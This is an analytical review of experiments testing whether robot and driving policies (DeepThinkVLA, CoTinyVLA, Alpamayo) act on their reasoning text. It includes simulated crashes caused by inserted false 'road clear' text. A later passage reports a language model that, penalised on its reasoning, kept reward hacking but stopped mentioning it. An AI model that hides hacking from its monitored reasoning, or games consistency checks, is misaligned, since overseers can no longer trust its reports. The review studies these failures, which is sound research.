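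The last two rows are better evidence that the trace directs the arm. All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene with the same objects, so the images cannot determine which task to do. In the last row, only the trace has the right object names, yet the arm completed the right task in 59.3% of episodes. Verbs and other words in the wrong instruction may have helped, but the policy had those in the third row too, so the 47.8-point gain over that row comes from the correct trace. Success rose on every task, from 3.3% to 90.0% for "turn on the stove" but only from zero to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

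Before running the last condition, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the trace, rather than the instruction, determines which object the arm goes for. They predicted that a correct trace would reduce the loss in success to only 5 to 15 points. The remaining loss was 38.0 points, which falsified the hypothesis under their own rules. The policy evidently uses both the trace and the instruction.

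Some of the 38.0-point loss may come from giving the policy two conflicting texts, and some from inserting the trace, rather than from the instruction's influence. Reinserting the policy's own trace changed the values in the next action by at most 0.024, compared with 0.126 after an object swap, but the researchers checked this in only one state and not over whole episodes.

The 47.8 points may also overstate the effect of the trace. Most of the replacement names refer to objects that are not in the scene, so the instruction that conflicted with the correct trace was often impossible to carry out. An instruction for another of the ten tasks would have been a harder test.

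Five recorded episodes of "turn on the stove" suggest that it matters whether the object named in the trace is in the scene. The instruction was correct in all five, but the trace replaced "stove" with another object. The arm succeeded in the three episodes where the replacement was a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene. In the other two, the replacement was cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm went for it. One of those traces called for turning the knob on the cream cheese. Five episodes of one task are weak evidence, but they are the most direct sign that the arm will go for the object in the trace when that object is in the scene.

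### Correcting the trace with TRUST

The other study, *When Reasoning Helps Action*, separates two properties a trace needs to help keep a robot safe. *Correctability* is whether a system can detect and improve unreliable reasoning while the policy is generating it. *Actionability* is whether such corrections change the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. This second property is close to causal dependence as defined earlier.

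To correct reasoning, the researchers built TRUST, a separate model that uses the camera images and an unfinished trace to predict whether the finished trace will be correct. They trained it for DeepThinkVLA on 47,298 of the policy's own traces, which a large model had labelled as correct or incorrect. When the predicted probability falls below a threshold, TRUST reweights the policy's ten most likely next tokens. With π(w) for the policy's probability of token *w*, and g(w) for the predicted log-odds of a correct trace if the policy chooses it, the new probability is

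π′(w) ∝ π(w) · exp[β · (g(w) − ḡ)]

where ḡ is the average of g over the ten tokens and β sets the strength, here 10. Suppose the gripper is empty, and the policy assigns 0.8 to "holding" and 0.2 to "approaching". If g is 0 for "holding" and 0.3 for "approaching" (a 50% and a 57% chance of a correct trace), the second token's weight grows by a factor of e³, or about 20. Its probability rises from 20% to 83%. The policy's weights do not change.

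The corrections made the reasoning text more accurate. As judged by Claude Opus 5, the share of correct claims rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for whether the arm was holding something, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for what to do next. But the success rate over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus fell slightly, from 78.86% to 78.26%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so it changed what the arm did but didn't make it better at the tasks.

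The researchers then replaced the traces entirely, running the same 100 episodes with each kind of text. The last column shows the gripper differences mentioned earlier for each type of edit, as a share of the edited chunks.

| Trace | Success | Gripper command differed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp state inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identity changed | 87% | 25.8% |
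| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Action inverted ("grasp" to "release") | 91% | 18.8% |
| Nonsense | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. In the last three rows, changing "grasp" to "release" should affect the gripper more than any other edit, but it altered the gripper commands about as often as removing the text did, and less often than nonsense did. Even these percentages may exaggerate the text's influence. Once two runs differ slightly, the arm reaches the object at different moments, which alone can make the gripper commands differ.

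### Grasping and releasing as stated

The same researchers compared the policy's statements with the movement of the robot's fingers. They searched the LIBERO-Plus traces for words about grasping or releasing, found them in 81%, and measured how the gap between the fingers changed over the next ten-step chunk. The fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, more than 2 millimetres in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and 2 millimetres or less in the remaining 76.1%.

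Not all of the 76.1% should be counted as failures to follow the text. The fingers should stay closed if the trace mentions grasping a bowl that the arm is already carrying, and they should stay open for now if the trace calls for picking up a bowl that is still 20 centimetres away. A keyword search can't distinguish these cases from a missed grasp, and the study does not report finger positions at the start of each chunk.

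A rough estimate suggests that most of the stillness is normal. Yin and colleagues' simulated demonstrations span about eight chunks each. An arm that picks up one object and puts it down closes its fingers once and opens them once, so the fingers would move in about two of the eight chunks, or 25%, close to the observed 23.9%. A different policy gives a similar figure. In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded the fingers as partly closed, which they describe as the state during movement, in 279 of 1,552 chunks, or 18%. Neither figure shows that the fingers were still at the right times, but even a policy that followed its text perfectly would leave them still in most chunks.

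When the fingers moved, they went in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time, which is harder to excuse than not moving. After the trace mentioned releasing, they closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%. Some of these mismatches may be timing errors. For example, the trace may already mention releasing the bowl while the fingers are still tightening around it. Such errors still matter to an operator who reads the trace to anticipate the next movement.

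With TRUST, the share of chunks with movement in the stated direction rose from 9.0% to 14.0%, and the share with movement against it fell from 14.9% to 10.4%. The share with any movement barely changed, from 23.9% to 24.4%. Task success did not change either, so the most likely explanation is that the corrected text described the arm's behaviour better, not that the arm began to follow the text.

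### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree about object names, but they agree about more than their headline results suggest. Before the experiment with four conditions, Trinh and colleagues tried other edits on all four LIBERO suites. Replacing every direction word in the trace with its opposite, such as "left" with "right" or "open" with "close", changed the success rate by at most 2.5 points in any suite, and shuffling the sentences changed it by at most 2. This fits the finding in *When Reasoning Helps Action* that inverting spatial claims and actions did no measurable harm.

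Much of it comes from what language determines in each task. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate from swapping object names in the reasoning trace, and from two controls that Yin and colleagues ran on their own policy.

| LIBERO suite | What language decides | Object names swapped | Random text | Text masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten tasks to do in one scene | −19.3 | −36.6 | −0.8 |
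| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | −6.2 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| Long | Little, since most scenes have only one task | −4.7 | −6.4 | −0.6 |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket, though each scene has only one task | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.0 |

(The −19.3 comes from the earlier experiments. The later run of the same edit gave the 20.8-point loss reported above.)

On three of the suites, a policy can do well by recognising the scene and ignoring most of the text. An experiment that mixes the suites will therefore show a much smaller effect than one that uses only the Goal suite. *When Reasoning Helps Action* does not state which suites its 100 substituted episodes came from.

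Sample size explains part of the rest, but perhaps not all of it. If a quarter of those episodes came from Goal, a 20.8-point loss there would mean about five extra failures, which are easy to miss among 100 episodes. But the object swap lowered success by 8.3 points on average across all four suites, and the 95% interval for the changed-identity row above rules out a loss of more than about 5 points.

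The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in every trace. The other team changed one category of claim at a time and left a trace alone if it contained no such claim, so the right name may have survived elsewhere in the text. TRUST had even less opportunity to affect the choice of object. The policy's claims about object identity, which seem to influence what the arm does, were already 94.4% correct, and steering did not improve them. It mainly corrected claims about grasping and the next action, which seem to have no effect on the arm.

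Yin and colleagues' controls complicate this account. On Goal, random text reduced success from 96.8% to 60.2%, but masking the text left it at 96.0%. (The published figures seem to mix two stages of training, whose success rates differ by less than a point on this suite.) They propose that the policy relies on a coherent trace when there is one and otherwise on "a strong visual-action prior", meaning habits of movement triggered by the camera images. This can't be the whole explanation on Goal, because the images don't determine the task. Without a trace, the policy must get the task from the instruction.

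Both studies are compatible with this result, in which the policy doesn't need the trace on these tasks but a wrong trace does harm. A correct trace repeats object names already in the instruction, so it adds little unless the instruction is wrong. The effect of a nonsense trace also depends on the kind of nonsense. When Trinh and colleagues also replaced the whole trace with random tokens, success on Goal fell only to 80.2%.

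One result counts against the idea that the arm simply goes for whatever object the trace names as its target. Trinh and colleagues had another language model, Llama 3.1, rewrite the traces into plausible but wrong plans, instructing it to name the wrong target and reverse directions. Success fell by just 0.5 points across the four suites. They suggest that the rewrites still mentioned many of the right objects. If so, the policy may respond more to which objects appear in the trace than to the statements about them. They do not report how often Llama changed the target, so many rewrites may instead have been too mild to test whether the arm follows the named target.

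### Removing the trace from CoTinyVLA

The largest effect of any edit was on CoTinyVLA, a policy with only 0.9 billion parameters built by Lee and colleagues. It generates a plan at the start of each episode, then a short note on the current step, the gripper and the next movement before each chunk of eight actions. The researchers edited this text in 20 episodes from each of two LIBERO suites.

| Edit | Spatial | Goal |
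|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Plan left empty | 80% | 40% |
| Plan for a different task | 75% | 35% |
| All reasoning removed | 0% | 0% |

The zeros show that the policy depends on having the reasoning text, but not necessarily on its content. The part of the network that produces the motion takes its input from a fixed position after the text. Removing the text changes that position, as Lee and colleagues point out, so the motion would probably fail even if the policy had never used the content.

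Their other experiments support this caution by showing that a policy can come to depend on an input just because it was always there during training. They trained two versions for half as long as the main model, one with reasoning text and one without. The version with the text succeeded on 87.6% of LIBERO-Plus Spatial tasks, and the version without it succeeded on 84.2%. The task therefore hardly requires the reasoning, but a policy trained with it can't act once it is removed. Similarly, blacking out the wrist camera reduced success to zero, whereas a version trained without that camera reached 84.1%.

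The edits to the plan are more informative because they keep the rest of the format. Both edits hurt performance much more on Goal, where language decides the task, than on Spatial, which suggests that the plan's content matters. However, a plan for the wrong task did worse than an empty one by only one episode out of 20 in each suite. If the arm followed the plan's meaning, a wrong plan should make it do the wrong task, while an empty plan should let it use the instruction. The small difference suggests that most of the loss came from the absence of the plan the policy expected.

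The policy always had a full plan in training, so an empty one is unfamiliar. Emptying the plan also disrupted the notes that followed. On Spatial, the stated step moved backwards in 13.0% of chunks, up from 0.8%. Lee and colleagues did not try nonsense text of the same length, which would help separate the effect of removing the plan's meaning from the effect of changing its familiar format. They also do not report whether the arm ever carried out the task in the substituted plan. On Goal, where every task is possible in the same scene, inserting another task's plan and counting how often the arm completes that task would test whether the plan steers the arm towards it.

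## Testing trained driving policies by editing reasoning and scenes

Several groups have tested released driving policies, mainly NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, by editing the reasoning or the scene. Their findings on how much the reasoning text affects the path range from a strong effect to none. Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models with similar names.

### Which Alpamayo models had a consistency reward

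*Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning with a consistency reward, but Manalu and colleagues report that the model NVIDIA released under that name had only supervised fine-tuning, and Nguyen and colleagues also describe it as lacking reinforcement learning. Results for the released model are therefore evidence about joint supervision, not about the reward. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) tested only this released model.

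Alpamayo 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* model page. Nguyen and colleagues say that stage was specifically meant to improve the match between text and action, so it very probably included the consistency reward. *CausalDriveBench* lists the reward for 1.5 but cites the report on R1, so the evidence is indirect.

| Study | R1 (supervised only) | 1.5 (probably had the reward) | Other policies |
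|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | AutoVLA, ORION |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | ORION |
| Mayumu and colleagues | Yes | No | None |
| *CausalDriveBench* (edit test) | No | Yes | OpenREAD, two general models |
| *When Reasoning Helps Action* | No | Yes | DeepThinkVLA |

### How far an edited sentence moves the path

Manalu and colleagues ran the Alpamayo models and AutoVLA on 349 recorded driving events, with three random seeds each. They let the policy generate its trace, changed the decision in it, and computed a new path from the same images and seed. One edit turned "nudge left" for a truck on the right into "nudge right" for a truck on the left. Because any rewording can disturb a policy, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. With D for the average distance between two paths,

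effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

The table gives the average effect in metres, with the shift from blanking the cameras for scale.

| Change | R1 | 1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meaningless tokens | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
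| No text | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Cameras blanked | 3.24 | 3.28 | 2.58 |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of decision, but deleting its text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. DeepThinkVLA behaved similarly on LIBERO-Goal, where masking the trace did almost no harm but wrong object names did a lot. AutoVLA, by contrast, needs some text, but the content matters much less.

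Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, because even the largest effect on 1.5 was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh yardstick, since a blind policy can go wrong in every way at once. It may be fairer to ask how far the path would move if the car obeyed the edited text. A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* falls ½bt² metres behind its original path after *t* seconds. Averaged over Alpamayo's 6.4-second path, the distance is

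b · 6.4² / 6 ≈ 6.8b

Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared would therefore shift the path by 6.8 metres on average. The observed 0.64 metres corresponds to braking at less than 0.1 metres per second squared, so the response looks weak by this standard too. The comparison is rough, because some edits require only a small sideways move, and a few scenes could have large responses despite the small average. The distance also has no sign, so it does not show whether the car moved in the direction the text stated.

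### Inserting a pedestrian into the text

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the direction. In CARLA, they inserted sentences written in each policy's own style. As a control, they reinserted the policy's own trace, which left Alpamayo's path exactly the same.

On an empty road, the sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance that 1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and a sentence about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 metres. These responses are also small for a single plan, equivalent to braking at about 0.2 metres per second squared.

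The small shifts in the planned path added up when the car drove. With the pedestrian sentence inserted at every step, the car was 1.6 metres behind its normal position after two seconds and 14.9 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. With the stopped-car sentence, it was 20.1 metres behind, about a third of the route. One likely reason is that the policy also takes in the car's recent movement, so once the car has slowed a little, the policy tends to plan a slower path at the next step. Small shifts in a single planned path, like those Manalu and colleagues measured, can therefore understate the effect of text that persists.

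An instruction to accelerate made no detectable difference to the distance driven on that road. On a suburban road, 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while generating text about nonexistent speed bumps and animals, but it finished the route every time when the instruction to accelerate replaced that text.

Nguyen and colleagues then put real obstacles on the road and inserted text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The policy had stopped for the obstacle in every trial with its own text. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials with the false text, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. They conclude that text can override the images when an obstacle is not visually prominent.

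Alpamayo was trained on real camera footage, so CARLA's images are unfamiliar to it and probably influence the path less than real ones would. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call their effect sizes upper bounds, but expect the directions to hold on real roads. That expectation is reasonable for the slowing and speeding up, but the crashes are less certain to carry over because they depend on how strongly the text influences the path relative to the images.

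ORION learned to drive in CARLA, so its results do not have this problem. Inserted text about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light raised its speed from 6.5 to about 8.2 metres per second. Replacing the trace with the word "depicts" repeated 150 times lowered its speed to 3.5. The text had a large effect on ORION's speed, but the effect was unrelated to the text's meaning.

### Five contradictory explanations that changed nothing

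*CausalDriveBench* reports the opposite result for Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the car was accelerating through a green light. The researchers replaced the policy's reasoning with five incompatible explanations, which called for caution near a pedestrian, an emergency stop at a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five predicted paths lay on top of one another, even when the researchers masked the camera images, the car's recent movement, or both. OpenREAD, another driving policy, produced different paths once the researchers masked its images.

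The benchmark's main text presents this as an existence proof from one scene, but its appendix draws a general conclusion that one scene cannot support, that current driving policies produce language in parallel with the path. The results appear only as plots and verbal ratings, and a shift of 0.35 metres in two seconds would be hard to see in a plot of a path tens of metres long.

With both images and movement masked, the inserted text was the only description of the situation left, so a small effect could not easily explain the result. Either the policy falls back on a fixed path when its inputs are so unfamiliar, or the text never reached the action expert. The researchers report no check that would rule out the second possibility. Nguyen and colleagues verified that their inserted text reached the action expert, so their result deserves more weight.

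A larger part of the benchmark put a changed premise, such as a light turning red, into the prompt instead of the policy's own reasoning trace. Across 1,000 such questions, Alpamayo 1.5's path moved meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8% of cases and hardly moved in 34.0%. Here too, the images contradicted the changed premise.

### Fewer collisions with corrected text

*When Reasoning Helps Action* tested the effect of replacing a policy's reasoning with more accurate text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its trace gave the green light for traffic going straight as a reason to accelerate. The researchers substituted a trace that gave the arrow as a reason to stop. The policy then planned a path that slowed the car towards a stop, and the error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

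The next experiment used TRUST, the steering method described in the previous section, on 888 simulated clips reconstructed from real drives. On a separate test set, steering raised the share of traces that the judge model rated correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 hard clips, where the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the human driver's path, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. TRUST changes only the text, so any real difference in driving must result from the changed text.

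The fall is statistically significant, but the published percentages imply a less favourable result on the remaining clips. "Best of four" means the policy generated four traces and used the one that TRUST's model scored highest.

| Clips with a collision | Unsteered | Best of four | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hard clips | 46 | 46 | 32 |
| Other 588 clips | 98 | 99 | 104 |
| All 888 clips | 144 | 145 | 136 |

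TRUST avoided 14 collisions on the hard clips but added six elsewhere, and the overall improvement is not significant. The hard clips were those where the unsteered car had its worst runs. Some of those runs were bad by chance, so any method could look better simply by running the clips again. The best-of-four runs had the same advantage but no fewer collisions, so this selection effect probably does not explain the whole gain.

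To show that the car acted on its words, the researchers searched the hard clips for statements about braking. TRUST raised their number from 2,701 to 6,066, and the "total speed change" after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. The paper does not define whether this total is a sum over all statements or an average per clip, and the difference is enormous:

| Reading of the total | Per statement, unsteered | Per statement, TRUST |
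|---|---|---|
| Sum over all statements | −0.003 m/s | −0.004 m/s |
| Average over 300 clips | −0.93 m/s | −1.19 m/s |

If the total is a sum, as the wording says, the car slowed by only a few millimetres per second after a braking statement, too little for a passenger to notice. If it is an average per clip, each statement came with a clear slowdown, but the car would have lost 24 metres per second per clip. That is plausible only if the car repeatedly sped up again or if the same slowdown was counted for several statements.

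Under either interpretation, the change per statement grew by about 27%, while the number of statements more than doubled. Most of the increase in the total therefore comes from more frequent braking statements. The measure is also biased toward finding a slowdown, because it compares the speed at the time of the statement with the lowest of three speeds recorded over the next second.

The car's average excess over the human driver's speed is a simpler and more convincing measure. It fell from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second when there was more text about braking, which matches what the text stated. Steering the model added about 81% to the computing time, so this version is not yet ready for use in a moving car.

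### What removing an object adds

Editing the text leaves the scene unchanged, so any difference in the path must result from the edit. But editing the text cannot show whether the cause it names is the real one. Testing that requires changing the scene, as in the earlier example of a cyclist in front of a red light.

Removal has the opposite weakness. The policy generates both a new trace and a new path, and the path may have changed because of the images alone. Separating the two influences takes four runs. These are invented speeds, in metres per second, three seconds after a car sees a cyclist:

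| Scene | Trace "slowing for the cyclist" | Trace "road clear, keeping speed" |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist present | 6 | 7 |
| Cyclist removed | 9 | 10 |

An ordinary removal test compares only the runs at 6 and 10 metres per second. The other two runs show that the text accounts for 1 of the 4 metres per second of difference, and the images for 3.

Manalu and colleagues applied removal to real footage. They took the object that each policy's trace named as the reason for its decision and erased it from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They did not restore the original trace after the removal, so they have no figure corresponding to the 9 in the table.

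None of the new traces still cited the missing object. This is encouraging evidence that the reasoning is grounded, meaning that the policies mention such objects because they are visible. The paths were less reliable. In one scene, 1.5 first generated "nudge right", citing a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it generated "nudge left", citing a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Their test also starts from objects the text mentions, so unlike the test by Foutter and colleagues, which inserts hazards, it cannot find hazards that the text leaves out.

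Mayumu and colleagues changed the images less selectively, blurring the front camera and covering 10% of its view. Among 265 usable outputs from R1, the text and path both changed in 221, and only the path changed in 38. They call the 38 cases silent failures because anyone monitoring the text would miss the change in behaviour. However, the unchanged text may still be correct, since a phrase like "slowing for the cyclist" can describe many different paths. They label the 221 cases faithful, but a blurred image can change the text and the path independently. A new random seed alone changed the text in 88 of their 100 clips.

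*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi, 2026) also disturbed R1's sensor inputs. Yu and colleagues, who labelled Alpamayo outputs by hand, report its finding that paths shifted 5.3 times as far when the reasoning text changed as when it did not. A change in the text could therefore be a useful warning that the path has shifted, but the finding does not show that the text caused the shift, because a worse disturbance is likely to change both.

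### Conflicting measures of agreement

The same R1 model produced Mayumu and colleagues' headline figure, a mean agreement of 48.3% between text and path over 300 outputs. That figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by action. The path matched 62.1% of statements about stopping, 69.0% of those about slowing, and all of those about keeping lane or nudging sideways. They also count 78 mismatches, which would be 26% of the outputs if no output had more than one. The mean may include outputs in which their keyword search found no action, but they do not explain the scoring, so the 48.3% figure does not show that text and path contradict each other in about half the outputs.

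Their stopping rule is also strict. It requires a final speed below 0.5 metres per second, so a car that brakes from 15 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared fails, because it is still moving at 2.2 metres per second when the 6.4-second path ends.

Two studies of the same model contradict each other on sideways movement. Mayumu and colleagues found that every stated nudge matched the path. Manalu and colleagues found that R1's path ended on the stated side in only 59 of 121 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, both about the rate expected by chance.

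The road itself may explain the low rates. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right of where the car was heading at the start. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, following the lane moves it sideways by

64² / (2 · 500) ≈ 4.1 metres

So a car that nudges half a metre left on a right-hand bend still ends up about 3.6 metres to the right. If left and right bends are equally common, a policy that carried out every nudge could score close to 50%. On the same data, AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes, perhaps because its statements about left and right more often describe full turns.

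Yu and colleagues based their 26% mismatch rate for Alpamayo 1.5's reliable traces on human judgements of whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre, not on a rule about where the path ended. Their figure is probably a better estimate, though they chose their scenes for variety.

### Whether reinforcement learning strengthened the link

Both studies that tested the two Alpamayo models found that 1.5 depends more on its text than R1 does. In Manalu and colleagues' test, the effect of a negated decision rose from 0.10 to 0.60 metres. In CARLA, the pedestrian sentence shortened R1's planned distance by 0.043 metres, about an eighth of its effect on 1.5. The stopped-car sentence had about a sixth of the effect, and the instruction to accelerate a little over half. (Nguyen and colleagues describe R1's effects as three to five times weaker, which does not match their own figures.)

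Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning. That fits the earlier worked example, in which a consistency reward made the motion depend somewhat on the text while the policy still generated both statements. But they also report that 1.5 has a stronger base model and more training data, either of which could have made the policy better at using its text. Manalu and colleagues contradict this description, stating that the two models differ only in post-training.

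Agreement, which the reward targets directly, rose from R1 to 1.5 in some of Nguyen and colleagues' scenes and fell in others. Within 10 metres of a stop sign, it rose from 59% to 95%. At 10 to 20 metres, it fell from 64% to 13% for a stopped car and from 86% to 55% for a green light.

To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would need to train one base model with and without it, then edit the reasoning text of both versions. NVIDIA has published reinforcement learning scripts that could serve as a starting point. None of these studies tested the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, but NVIDIA provides a configuration for running it in AlpaSim, the simulator used in the TRUST experiments.

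## How much a trained policy's safety statement is worth as evidence

If a policy is more likely to generate "yielding to the cyclist" when the car then yields than when it doesn't, the statement gives a passenger evidence that the car will yield. An assessor can measure this difference without knowing how the policy produced the statement.

### Comparing two rates

The likelihood ratio of the statement is

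LR = P("yielding" | the car will yield) / P("yielding" | the car will not yield)

The odds that the policy will yield, given its statement, are the odds before reading the statement multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the statement doesn't change the odds, so it is worthless as evidence even if it usually comes true.

Suppose three policies each approach a cyclist 1,000 times, and each yields 900 times:

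| Policy | "Yielding" when it yields (of 900) | "Yielding" when it does not (of 100) | Agreement | LR | Chance of yielding after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tracks the motion | 810 | 20 | 89% | 4.5 | 97.6% |
| Text unrelated to the motion | 810 | 90 | 82% | 1 | 90% |
| Always generates "yielding" | 900 | 100 | 90% | 1 | 90% |

With the first policy, the statement raises the odds from 9:1 to about 40:1. The third policy has the highest agreement, so it would receive the highest average consistency reward, but its statement gives the passenger no new information.

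The absence of the statement can matter even more. When the first policy does not generate "yielding", the car yields in only 90 of 170 cases (53%), so a remote operator should prepare to intervene. The third policy never gives the operator this warning.

A cautious statement can also be evidence that a hazard is present, whether or not the car responds to it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5 generated text calling for caution in 55% of samples with a hazard and 15% of ordinary samples. The text is therefore some evidence of a hazard, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (0.55/0.15). A vision-based detector did better, with rates of 71% and 11% and a ratio of about 6.5.

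The same policy's text was much less informative about its motion. In a simulator, the researchers placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead of the car and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of traces calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. In this test, someone reading "stop" could infer which way the other vehicle was facing, but almost nothing about the planned distance. Turning the vehicle also changed the camera images, so the test does not isolate the text's influence.

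### Why an overall score misleads

Developers often report one agreement score for all traces. Suppose 90% of a policy's traces state "keep speed" and match the motion 90% of the time, while 10% state "brake" and match 40% of the time. Overall agreement is

0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.85

If the car always either brakes or keeps its speed, 1,000 traces divide as follows:

| Trace | Car brakes | Car keeps its speed |
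|---|---|---|
| "Brake" | 40 | 60 |
| "Keep speed" | 90 | 810 |

The policy scored 85%, but most of its braking statements are wrong, and it doesn't announce 90 of the 130 braking events.

The braking statement is still evidence. Its likelihood ratio is (40/130)/(60/870), or about 4.5, the same as for the first policy in the cyclist example. But this car brakes only 13% of the time, so the statement raises the chance of braking to just 40%. An assessor needs the base rate as well as the ratio.

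An overall score also gives developers little reason to fix the statements that matter most. Raising the match rate for "keep speed" from 90% to 95% would add 4.5 points to the score, while doubling the match rate for "brake" would add only 4.

### What agreement never tests

A trace can match the car's motion and still omit a hazard. If the car is heading for a cyclist without slowing or turning, the trace "keeping lane at a steady speed" is consistent with its motion. In the hazard samples of Cercola and colleagues, 45% of traces did not call for slowing or stopping, although some of these may have mentioned the obstacle. A consistency reward gives the policy no reason to mention a hazard. It may also discourage doing so, because each additional commitment in the trace could fail to match the action.

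The trace can also be false. Yu and colleagues labelled Alpamayo 1.5 traces for *Drive the Thoughts*. Traces about following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but traces about yielding were reliable in only 3 of 8. Eight cases is a small sample, but a passenger near a cyclist cares about whether the car will yield.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested for false claims in *ReactBench-AD* by adding a stationary car to real driving scenes, directly in the policy's path. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and the newer Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often generated an intention to keep its distance, as if the car were moving. A path that continues towards the stationary car may fit that text quite well.

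General statements of caution are a subtler problem because they are rarely false. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested general vision-language models on road scenes from Bangladesh and found that they recommended at least one appropriate action in 67% to 73% of scenes, but the full correct set in less than 2%. The models often recommended slowing down and preparing to brake, but struggled with more specific responses, such as watching an area hidden from view. If a driving policy generated "proceed with caution" in every scene, the phrase would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for any hazard.

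Finally, a car can follow its stated plan and still be unsafe. Theodoridis and colleagues also added pedestrians to the scenes. The Alpamayo models usually named the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but most of their plans still led to a collision. Even in the most favourable condition, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe. Among its plans that ended in a collision, the average reduction in impact speed was up to 10 km/h, depending on the condition. Many of these plans therefore slowed the car, as stated, but not enough. A rule that only checks whether the car slows could count them as consistent with the stated reasoning.

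### Why a trained score is no longer independent

Suppose a rule checks 1,000 outputs, of which 700 match and 300 do not. It passes all 700 matches, but also 100 of the mismatches because it parses their wording incorrectly. Passing the check is then evidence of a match, with a likelihood ratio of 1/(100/300), or 3.

Now suppose training rewards passing and corrects the 200 mismatches that the rule can detect. All 1,000 outputs then pass, including the 100 remaining mismatches, so the ratio falls to 1. True agreement rises from 70% to 90% and the score rises from 80% to 100%, but the rule can no longer distinguish matches from mismatches. In practice, training might also produce more of the mismatches that the rule misses.

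Yu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They reconstructed the consistency rule from *Alpamayo-R1* and applied it to 100 reliable traces from Alpamayo 1.5, which was probably trained with the original rule. The reconstructed rule labeled 78 outputs consistent, close to the 74 that people judged consistent, but it caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 matching outputs. Labeling every output consistent would have matched the human judgments in 74 cases, compared with the rule's 70. The reconstruction may differ from NVIDIA's rule, though, and the original may have had the same weaknesses before training.

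The closest evidence from language models comes from a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026): signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the penalised content. An agreement reward does not penalise any particular content, but where it changes the text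 instead of the motion, the mention of the cyclist might disappear along with the promise to slow.

### The case for acting through the text

Training could also make the statements better evidence, if it makes the motion depend on them. Suppose a policy generates "yielding" in half of its approaches to a cyclist. Before training, the car yields 60% of the time after that statement and 50% of the time after any other. After training, these rates are 95% and 10%. The statement's likelihood ratio rises from about 1.2 to about 17, which makes it much more useful for predicting whether the car will yield.

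The gain in safety is less certain. In the example, training makes the policy more predictable, but the car yields in 52.5% of approaches, slightly less than the 55% before training, because the policy still generates "yielding" only half the time. The hazard test by Foutter and colleagues, described earlier, only weakly supports their argument that training for faithful reasoning better prepares a policy to recognise and respond to rare hazards.

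Theodoridis and colleagues provide better evidence on what the text contributes. They generated traces for scenes with and without an added object, then swapped them. The four combinations of image and trace separate the effect of the image from that of the text. Most of the reduction in collisions came from the images. Accurate text also helped when the object was visible, since paths were safer with the trace written for that scene than with the trace written for the scene without the object.

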